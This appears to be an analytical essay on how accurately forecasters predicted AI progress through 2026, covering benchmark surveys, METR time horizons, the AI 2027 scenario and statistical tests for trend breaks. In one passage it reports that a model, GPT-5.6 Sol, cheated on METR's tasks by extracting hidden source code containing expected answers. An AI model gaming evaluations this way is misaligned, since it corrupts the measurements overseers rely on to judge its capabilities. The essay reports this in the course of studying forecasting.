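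Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained it. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Old data therefore accounts for roughly half of the error, measured as a ratio. The other half arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, while many respondents were extrapolating growth of two or three times a year.

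These respondents were more bullish about AI than almost anyone, but they erred in both directions. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. They also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later, so a person's general view of AI's future was a poor guide to how much to trust their forecast for the year.

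### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel surveys the same groups every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes its aim as tracking the numerical beliefs of experts, superforecasters and the general public. LEAP uses the term "expert" broadly. According to its *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025 comprised 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. The public group is weighted to resemble the US population, but it probably knows more about AI than the public does because it consists mostly of people who had been especially engaged in earlier studies.

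Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel. The record was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

The first part of that miss was avoidable. More than six months before Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, the median respondent to the AI Digest survey had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Whether the rest was avoidable is less clear, because it depends on where the trend line starts. A straight line from o3's 24% in December 2024 through the score a year later reaches about 53% by September 2026. An S-curve, which allows for the slow start and finish typical of benchmark scores, reaches about 54%. If the trend starts from the 2% record just before o3, the straight line reaches about 66% and the S-curve about 87%. All four projections fall short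 of 94%, but a forecaster who projected 87% would have been only mildly surprised.

The panel's forecasts were also far too low on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers answers from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted a record score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 had reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was also too low, though it was well above the average of the experts, the superforecasters and the public. A quarter of the superforecasters, however, expected at least 60% by 2030.

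This miss is less dramatic than a five-year error sounds. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, three different ones in total. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would get five or more of the 15 right about one time in six. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, or eight out of 15. The same model would get eight or more right by luck less than 1% of the time. But one solved problem per earlier model is hardly enough to establish a trend that either score could have broken.

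METR's time horizon gives a longer series. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which respondents forecast the length of task that AI would complete 80% of the time. The longest horizon at that success rate was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

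The predictions for December were plausible. At the old doubling time of 212 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 3.45 hours by the end of the year, almost exactly what the experts and superforecasters predicted. At the faster doubling time of 118 days, it would reach 6.7 hours. METR measured both doubling times at 50% success, so these calculations assume that the 80% horizon grows at a similar pace. The two professional groups were therefore as surprised as someone who had followed the slower trend.

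Their longer forecasts are much harder to defend. The institute also asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Even the slower trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. The median expert expected about 1.2 doublings in the eight months to December 2026, but expected the next 1.2 to take more than three years. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or of long tasks to train on, but without one the experts' two answers are inconsistent. The public's answer would require the pace to fall drastically.

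All three groups have revised their forecasts upwards. In the summer of 2025 and again in this survey, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Between the two, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The superforecasters had been below the experts and have nearly caught up. On the eight-hour question, the superforecasters' forecast was two years earlier than the experts', which reverses the order of the two groups in the XPT. Superforecasters therefore no longer expect the slowest progress on every AI question.

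The newest wave with comparable published results, from June and July 2026, contains no new benchmark forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists predicted the effects of AI separately for slow and rapid progress. The median expert expects Americans born in 2100 to live to 85 if AI advances slowly and to 95 if rapidly. This format should eventually make surprise easier to interpret, since it separates a wrong guess about the pace of AI from a wrong guess about its effects.

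Converting other LEAP figures into surprisals requires care. One question asked which of three scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best match reality in 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* noticed that panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario. An answer of 30% for rapid progress may therefore mean that the panellist expects 30% of the panel to choose it, not that they see a 30% chance of it happening.

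### Which misses a trend line would have avoided

Across all 38 resolved questions in the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the medians beat the algorithm. Some questions were easy for the algorithm because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. On AI benchmarks, its advantage depends on how much data is available.

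| Forecast | Prediction | Simple extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, June 2023 (Hypermind) | 72.5% | 85% | 86.4% |
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 12.7% | little above 7% | 50.3% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 62% | 55% to 66% | 82% |
| Revenue, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | $13 to $19 billion | $30.4 billion |

MMLU is the clearest case of forecasters failing to use available data. Hypermind's forecasters and the superforecasters in the XPT both did this, so their surprise was no reason to think that progress had sped up. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) supports this conclusion with evidence from 36 model sizes. It finds that overall scores on MMLU and a second large benchmark rise fairly smoothly, along an S-curve, with the computing power used in training.

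Extrapolating the trend would also have missed the results on MATH, Cybench and revenue. In those cases, the extrapolation's miss is better evidence of a break than the forecasters' surprise, because we know exactly what went into the extrapolation. But each miss is evidence about only one series. Minerva's leap on MATH came largely from methods aimed at mathematics, and MMLU, which covers many subjects, was on its trend line a few months later.

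The Olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro had no usable trend line, and this will keep happening with other tests. Organisers prefer to ask about tests that current models fail, because forecasts for a test that AI has nearly mastered are dull. Such tests are usually new, with only a few, low scores. Tournament questions therefore tend to cover tests where extrapolation is least reliable, so large misses should be common even when general progress is steady.

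## When people who extrapolate trends are surprised

METR's time horizon tests trend-tracking forecasters better than a new benchmark does, because by January 2026 the series went back to 2019. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of it that month, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low. Most of her surprise came from her choice of which past period to extrapolate, even though her surprise should be about as informative as anyone's, since she knew the measure well and had stated a median and a range in advance.

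### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66) after correcting a modelling mistake. On 5 March Cotra revised her forecast and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

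That is a large change in seven weeks. A lognormal curve through her January median and 80th percentile puts the probability of a horizon above 100 hours at about 1%, or 6.7 bits of surprisal.

To see where the change came from, we can extrapolate from the same starting point at different rates. If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it is

$$H(t)=H_0\times 2^{t/d}.$$

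The first column of results below comes from Cotra's calculations in footnotes to her March post. She also noted that she should have counted from 24 November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and the last column uses that date.

| Period used | Doubling time | End of 2026, from 5 hours on 1 January | End of 2026, from 5 hours on 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours | 19 hours |
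| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

In January she had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent pace was faster. She took the rate since 2024 seriously but did not calculate what it implied, and she mostly ignored the rate for 2025 alone.

Switching to the 2025 rate raises the forecast from 24 hours to 54, which is more than half of the increase to 100 on a logarithmic scale. Counting from the right date raises it to 68, about another sixth. Only the last quarter or so, from 68 hours to 100, required the new measurement of twelve hours in early February, which grows to about 100 by 31 December at the 2025 rate. She could therefore have made roughly three quarters of her revision in January.

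### Was Opus 4.6 above the trend?

The new measurement was less extraordinary than the revision suggests. On the updated set of tasks that METR used for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours. Two and a half months of growth would bring that to 6.8 hours at the slowest of the three rates and 8.7 at the fastest. The twelve hours measured for Opus 4.6 is nearly six months ahead of the slow trend but only about seven weeks ahead of the fast one, and the measurement's 95% interval contains both projections.

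Leaving out a few tasks could have removed even that gap. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons using only the tasks it keeps private. Most models' horizons barely changed, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to what the slow trend predicted. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose problems are public and on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR considers the scores legitimate, so the recalculation is no reason to prefer the lower figure. But a forecaster who takes the 12-hour figure as a sign of a trend break is relying heavily on a handful of tasks.

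Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either. She looked at the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and found that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four every time. Only five of the 19 had measured human times, and the rest were estimates. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler from precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. These are sensible reasons to revise a forecast, though nobody can check them against a trend line.

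She wasn't the only forecaster to find Opus 4.6 surprising. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes its author's surprise at Opus 4.5 and at OpenAI's coding model of the time. The author thought little of this at first, because some models will always be well above a trend, but then Opus 4.6 beat expectations that already took Opus 4.5 into account. A second miss after an update is better evidence of a broken trend than the first. Publishing the expectation as a number would have made the evidence stronger, since someone who had updated to the slow trend could have written the same post as someone who had updated to the fast one.

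Cotra's record makes her surprise somewhat more informative. Her December 2024 forecasts overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in the AI Digest survey, so we can't dismiss her 2026 underestimate as the habit of someone who always expects too little. The miss changed her broader view less than one might expect. She had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, had since heard from other forecasters that this was a bit high, and in March decided that 10% was about right again.

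### The later measurements

The next models did not settle the matter that spring, because Cotra's median of 24 hours was already beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under each way of scoring the cheating:

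| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

On the first line, progress had stalled since February and Cotra's January forecast looked too high. On the second, the model had already passed her 80th percentile with six months to go. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of other benchmarks and partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable when assessing risk, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result can't also be used to test the trend.

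On 20 November, METR published new measurements from a suite of much longer tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

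If "about a working week" means 40 hours, it is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well short of her March guess. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 gives about 44 hours by 20 November at the rate since 2024, and about 56 at the 2025 rate. Progress therefore looks close to the trend already visible in January, and it seems Cotra was right to raise her forecast but raised it too far. This judgement is rough because "about a working week" is vague and the tasks have changed, and another record before the end of December could change it.

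METR's new tasks also include some that a computer can't easily grade, and the models did much worse on those. The models designed evaluations, but METR staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster could therefore be right about the time horizon and still overestimate how much AI can do for a research team.

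### Why long horizons are hard to extrapolate

Changing the tasks can change the trend's slope as well as its level. METR (2026) had already replaced its task suite once, on 29 January, two weeks after Cotra's forecast. The new suite reduced the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Starting from five hours at the beginning of the year, the old doubling time gives about 51 hours by year-end and the new one about 86. This change in the projection required no new model, and it is larger than the difference between using the rate since 2024 and the rate for 2025.

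Errors in the human times matter less for the slope. In METR's data, about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about how fast the horizon is growing and still find that the next figure is half or double the forecast. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

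Each doubling also may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI rises with the time they take people. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 5 minutes in 2023 and o1's was 39 minutes at the end of 2024. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 may therefore have come from crossing this easier range. Almost all of the growth in 2025 was above it, which makes the 2025 rate more impressive than the same rate a year earlier.

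At the long end of the scale, the time horizon may again become easier to extend. Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among a team, but they can divide a month-long project. Most projects lasting many months may be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks and manage one another might be able to complete projects of almost any length. The measured horizon would then jump, and a forecaster would see a dramatic break in the trend even if the agents had improved at the usual pace. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

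### Choosing the window

After her miss, Cotra concluded that she would have done better to use only the previous year to forecast the next. That rule works well for 2026: the 2025 rate implies an elevenfold rise over a year, close to the tenfold rise implied by the latest reported doubling time of 3.6 months.

Extrapolating from the latest year instead of the longer trend would hardly have helped predict 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the time horizon at around 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The 2024 rate would have predicted a fourfold rise in 2025 and the historical rate a little over threefold, but the horizon rose about elevenfold.

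A trend fitted to a short window reflects a change in pace sooner, but the window contains few models, so chance affects the result more. METR's early suggestion that progress had sped up in 2024 relied on only six data points. In August 2025, Greenblatt put that year's doubling time at around 135 days, and by December the figure for the full year was about 106 days. Greenblatt had also seen good arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August, when GPT-5's was a little over two. Anyone who expected eight hours was disappointed, while people who had extrapolated a slower trend looked too cautious that same year.

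So Cotra had good reason not to rely entirely on the latest rate, but her interval didn't fully reflect this uncertainty. Suppose that in January a forecaster gives equal odds to the 2019–2025 rate and the rate since 2024. Half of the probability should then be centered around 43 hours, so the chance of more than 43 hours should be at least 25%. Cotra gave a 20% chance to anything above 40. If the forecaster also gives some weight to the 2025 rate, the upper end should be higher still. The three rates alone produce forecasts from 16 to 54 hours, a wider range than her 15 to 40, even before allowing for any error in measuring the models.

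### Todd's two errors

Benjamin Todd made much the same mistake. He traced his slow forecasts to two errors, and the first was placing many of them halfway between the old trend and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 16 and 43 hours is about 26, close to Cotra's 24.

If both trends are equally likely, the midpoint between them is a defensible median, and it limits the error to a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. But a forecaster who chooses it should expect to miss by that much, because the result will probably be near one trend or the other. If the faster trend continues, the miss shows the forecaster which trend was right. It isn't evidence of a new break, though someone who hears only that an experienced forecaster was too low will probably think it is.

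The second error was about how to read percentages. Todd had not appreciated that on a benchmark a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. The formula behind the ECI explains why. If the expected score is $p$, rearranging it gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha(C-D).$$

The left side, the log-odds of the score, rises linearly with capability $C$, but the score itself doesn't.

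| Change in score | Percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects two more points every year will forecast 12% four years later, while someone who expects the same yearly step in log-odds will forecast 42%, and 86% three years after that. If the second forecast is right, the first forecaster will report a sudden breakthrough in the middle of the curve, even though capability has been rising at a constant rate.

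This problem of scale explains only part of why Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low. The record's log-odds rose by about 0.8 in the year after o3's result, and then by 3.1 in the nine months to September 2026. Even a forecaster who extrapolated log-odds from the latest full year would have been far too low. The trend in mathematics may have had its own break, which would also fit Todd's other large miss. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard exercises with known answers and original work.

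Todd says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and his forecasts have been more accurate since. He predicted that the 80% time horizon would reach about 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of 5 to 9, which was roughly twice what most of the LEAP panel expected. He thinks this forecast is on track, but that his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue may be too high. If his forecasts are now sometimes too high and sometimes too low, his next surprise will be stronger evidence that a trend has broken than his earlier ones were, though two forecasts are little evidence of that pattern.

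### Forecasters who expected acceleration

*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The scenario, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes AI progress speeding up as AI systems take over more of AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%.

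Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The gap in revenue then widened. The largest AI company in the scenario had revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic, according to Todd, was earning around $65 billion.

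The forecasters were not surprised by how fast AI advanced in 2025, but that doesn't mean the trend held. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year and a forecaster predicts a rise of 20 next year. If it rises by 13, progress is at 65% of the predicted pace but 30% faster than before. If it rises by 15, progress is at 75% of the predicted pace but 50% faster than before. The same rise can therefore disappoint the forecaster and look like a break to someone who expected the old trend to continue.

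People who predicted a break in the trend should be calm if it happens and disappointed if it doesn't, so their calm is slight evidence for a break. Calm is evidence against a break only when it comes from people who expected the old trend to continue. A listener therefore needs to know what a forecaster predicted before inferring anything from their lack of surprise.

It also has to be clear which prediction is being tested. Progress on METR's 80% coding horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the authors' model had projected for a scenario like *AI 2027*. But the graph they originally published contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve. The same measurements are therefore on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on whether they are compared with the model's projection or the published graph.

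The authors' own forecasts also differed from the scenario. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, about two years later than in *AI 2027*. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that agentic coding had advanced faster than they expected over the previous three to five months, and shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Progress was ahead of their latest forecasts but still behind their scenario. In November, after METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the implied acceleration "very unexpected" and put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their surprise is harder to dismiss than Cotra's because they had forecast acceleration all along, so choosing too slow a window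 can't be the whole explanation.

### The Olympiad bet

Forecasters who disagree about trends sometimes have no trend to consult. In late 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether powerful AI would arrive through steady improvement. Christiano thought it would, and that forecasters could learn a lot by extrapolating. Yudkowsky expected sharper jumps and distrusted the extrapolations. They looked for a near-term event they disagreed about and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad.

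Christiano put the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the 2025 contest at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. The gold-medal results of July 2025 therefore carried at least 3.6 bits of surprisal for Christiano and at most 2.6 for Yudkowsky. Because Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, someone who had considered their views equally credible should now favor Yudkowsky's by at least two to one, if the two numbers represent what those views predicted.

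That modest shift is weak evidence about whether a trend broke. Like the XPT's forecasters a year later, Christiano had no series of Olympiad scores to work from. He reached his figure by judging difficulty from past problems and medal thresholds. Although he is known for extrapolating trends, he didn't extrapolate one here, so that reputation gives his surprise no extra weight. Yudkowsky also thought the result was unlikely.

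Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that an AI could solve the contest's hardest problem, usually the sixth. The systems that reached gold in 2025 all failed problem six. If the two men had bet on the hardest problem instead, the 2025 results would have counted slightly in Christiano's favour.

### What a tracker should publish

When a forecaster who extrapolates trends is surprised, the surprise is useful only if other people can repeat the extrapolation. To do that, they need to know the data series, the time window used to fit the trend, the prediction interval and the date of the forecast.

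The description of the series has to include its version and scoring rules. "METR's time horizon" was not specific enough in 2026, when METR changed its tasks twice and one model scored either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The tracker should also say what happens to the forecast if the tasks change, for example that the starting point and slope will be recalculated on the new tasks.

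People may reasonably prefer a different series. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for research work inside their companies. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so the two series could lead to different conclusions about whether a trend has broken, which would not happen if the gap were constant. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), of the *AI 2027* team, wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they couldn't tell what horizon, if any, would amount to automating a programmer's job, and turned to revenue and to how much AI speeds up engineers.

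The tracker should explain the choice of window as well as state its start date, and should give the forecast under at least one other window. If Cotra had printed forecasts of 16, 43 and 54 hours next to her median in January, her readers could have seen in February that Opus 4.6 was much further from 16 hours than from 54. She might also have chosen a different median.

Readers can use a forecast's interval to judge how large a miss has to be before it counts as evidence that the trend has broken. The interval should cover both uncertainty about the rate and measurement error. For METR's horizon, measurement error alone is often a factor of two in either direction. For Opus 4.6, a factor of two around the fast trend's projection gives a range of about 4 to 17 hours, and the measured 12 hours is well inside it.

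A forecast's date shows what the forecaster could have known. Requiring a dated forecast also prevents us from mistaking familiarity with a chart for a forecast. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that if he had to follow one number it would be the ECI. Yet in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he recalls that the coding agents of late 2025 surprised him, even though the index was still on the faster trend it had followed since 2024. He was finishing a video about why experts had become less bullish when the mood changed. A dated forecast for coding agents would have shown whether they had improved faster than the trend implied or whether he had never worked out what it implied for them.

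## Statistical tests of whether the trend changed

Anyone with release dates and scores can test whether a trend broke, without asking what people expected. They still have to choose a measure, a curve and a baseline period, and these choices can change the result as much as they changed the forecasts for 2026.

### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts, which runs the researcher surveys, has also searched the history of technology for sudden leaps. To compare inventions as different as cotton gins and ships, it expresses each leap as the number of years of progress it was worth at the earlier rate. If a record of $y_0$ had been rising by $r$ a year and reaches $y_1$ after $T$ more years, the size of the jump is

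$$J=\frac{y_1-y_0}{r}-T.$$

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units and had been gaining two a year. Five years later, a new version reaches 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is equivalent to 95 years of progress at that rate.

AI Impacts counts a jump as substantial if it equals ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equals a hundred. Across 37 technological trends, the project found ten events that were both large and clear departures from an established path. This count doesn't measure how common such jumps are, because the researchers sought out technologies that people had suggested as examples of them.

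Two of the project's rules are useful for AI. First, the researchers call a jump "robust" only if one of them judges that the earlier data followed a clear trend, because it isn't surprising when a new point misses a line drawn through sparse or scattered data. Second, they keep the old rate as their best guess after one jump and switch to a faster rate only after two jumps in a row.

No AI release comes near being ten years ahead of trend, but the same formula can measure smaller jumps in months. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set the previous record of 130.0 twelve weeks earlier. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record had risen by about 3 points a year, and at that rate o1-mini was two years ahead of trend. At 8 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the whole period before April 2024, it was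 seven months ahead. Measuring the trend over a slow stretch just before a release makes the release look like a bigger jump.

### Eight curves and four measures

A single jump can't show whether the pace changed afterwards. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI tested for such a change by fitting several curves to early results and checking which best predicted later ones. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. Epoch AI built the last two by applying the same type of formula as the ECI to individual questions.

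It then fitted eight curves to each measure, where $t$ is time in years and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate straight lines | Constant, but different for reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One or two joined segments | Constant, with at most one change |
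| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises very gradually |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$ | Rises if $p$ is above 1 |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at time $t_0$ |

A flexible curve will always fit the past at least as well as a simpler one it contains, so a good fit to old data proves little. Epoch AI therefore used an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the first few results, recorded how badly the curve predicted the later ones, added one more result to the fitting data and repeated the process. It measured the errors over several periods but chose six months in advance as the main one. For $n$ later results, the error is

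$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted score and $y_i$ the actual one.

One step of this can be reproduced from Epoch AI's published scores, using a window that ends in June 2025 with o3-pro. Over the next six months, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro set records. A single straight line fitted to every record-holder in the window since GPT-3.5 underpredicts all three, with an error of about 4.5 points. A line fitted only to the reasoning models has an error of about 1.8 points.

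If the window ends a year earlier, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a straight line predicts about 130 for September 2024 and 131 for December. The actual records were 136.6 and 142.7. The split curve would not have helped, because there were no reasoning models yet to fit a second line to. This kind of test can confirm a break only after enough later models have appeared.

The split curve also has an advantage over its rivals because Epoch AI drew it knowing that reasoning models had turned out to matter. The piecewise line's breakpoint has to be estimated from the data, and adding one incurs a statistical penalty. Still, a forecaster in early 2025 knew which models were reasoning models, and so could have used the split to make forecasts soon after the change.

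Epoch AI checked whether its results depended on how it prepared the data. A chart of record-holders can appear to speed up just because companies release models more often, so Epoch repeated the analysis once with daily values interpolated between records and once with only the main numbered releases from three large companies. The broad conclusions were the same.

In its stability test, Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve depended on one unusual model. It removed each observation in turn, or each block of 10% of the days in the daily data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns also counted as one of the best-performing curves. In the June 2025 example, leaving out any one of the three later models doesn't change the order. Epoch AI describes the procedure as approximate, and the 5% threshold is not the significance level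 of a formal test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The split curve predicted these three best. It has a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a slope roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the results don't show whether progress moved to a new steady pace or is still speeding up. These two possibilities may lead to similar forecasts for next year, but they lead to very different ones for five years out.

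WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies have not trained models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The benchmark also had only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a real break. WeirdML V2 is therefore weaker evidence against acceleration than the other three are for it.

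### A break while people talked of a wall

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated that the top ECI score rose by roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after. The first figure is much less certain, because GPT-3.5's score is known so imprecisely that the rise from it to GPT-4, a year later, could have been anywhere from 4 to 22 points. But the recent pace can also be compared with that of non-reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that since September 2024 their top score has risen by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models.

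The time horizon shows a similar change. According to *METR Time Horizons*, it grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. On a logarithmic scale, the new slope is 2.1 times as steep. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, when companies could no longer increase spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. It had not returned by November 2026.

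April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. The two dates don't conflict, because if scores jumped in September, a bent line with no gap would have to bend earlier to reach the higher scores.

The break came while people were saying that pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, was hitting a wall, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. They had some grounds for this, since the ECI record rose by less than 2 points in the 13 months after GPT-4. But even the non-reasoning models kept improving, and the reasoning models soon surpassed them.

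Under AI Impacts' rule, an observer would have adopted a faster trend in December 2024, when o1 became the second reasoning model in a row to score far above the old trend line. Anyone who waited for widespread astonishment would have been late, because the break was visible in the scores before it was widely discussed. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist recalls people "freaking out" about the 2024 break only once it was clear that it had happened. ChatGPT, by contrast, caused huge astonishment even though its scores were close to the old trend.

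### Claude Mythos Preview

The next dispute was about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. In its system card, published on 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic used its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in the card.

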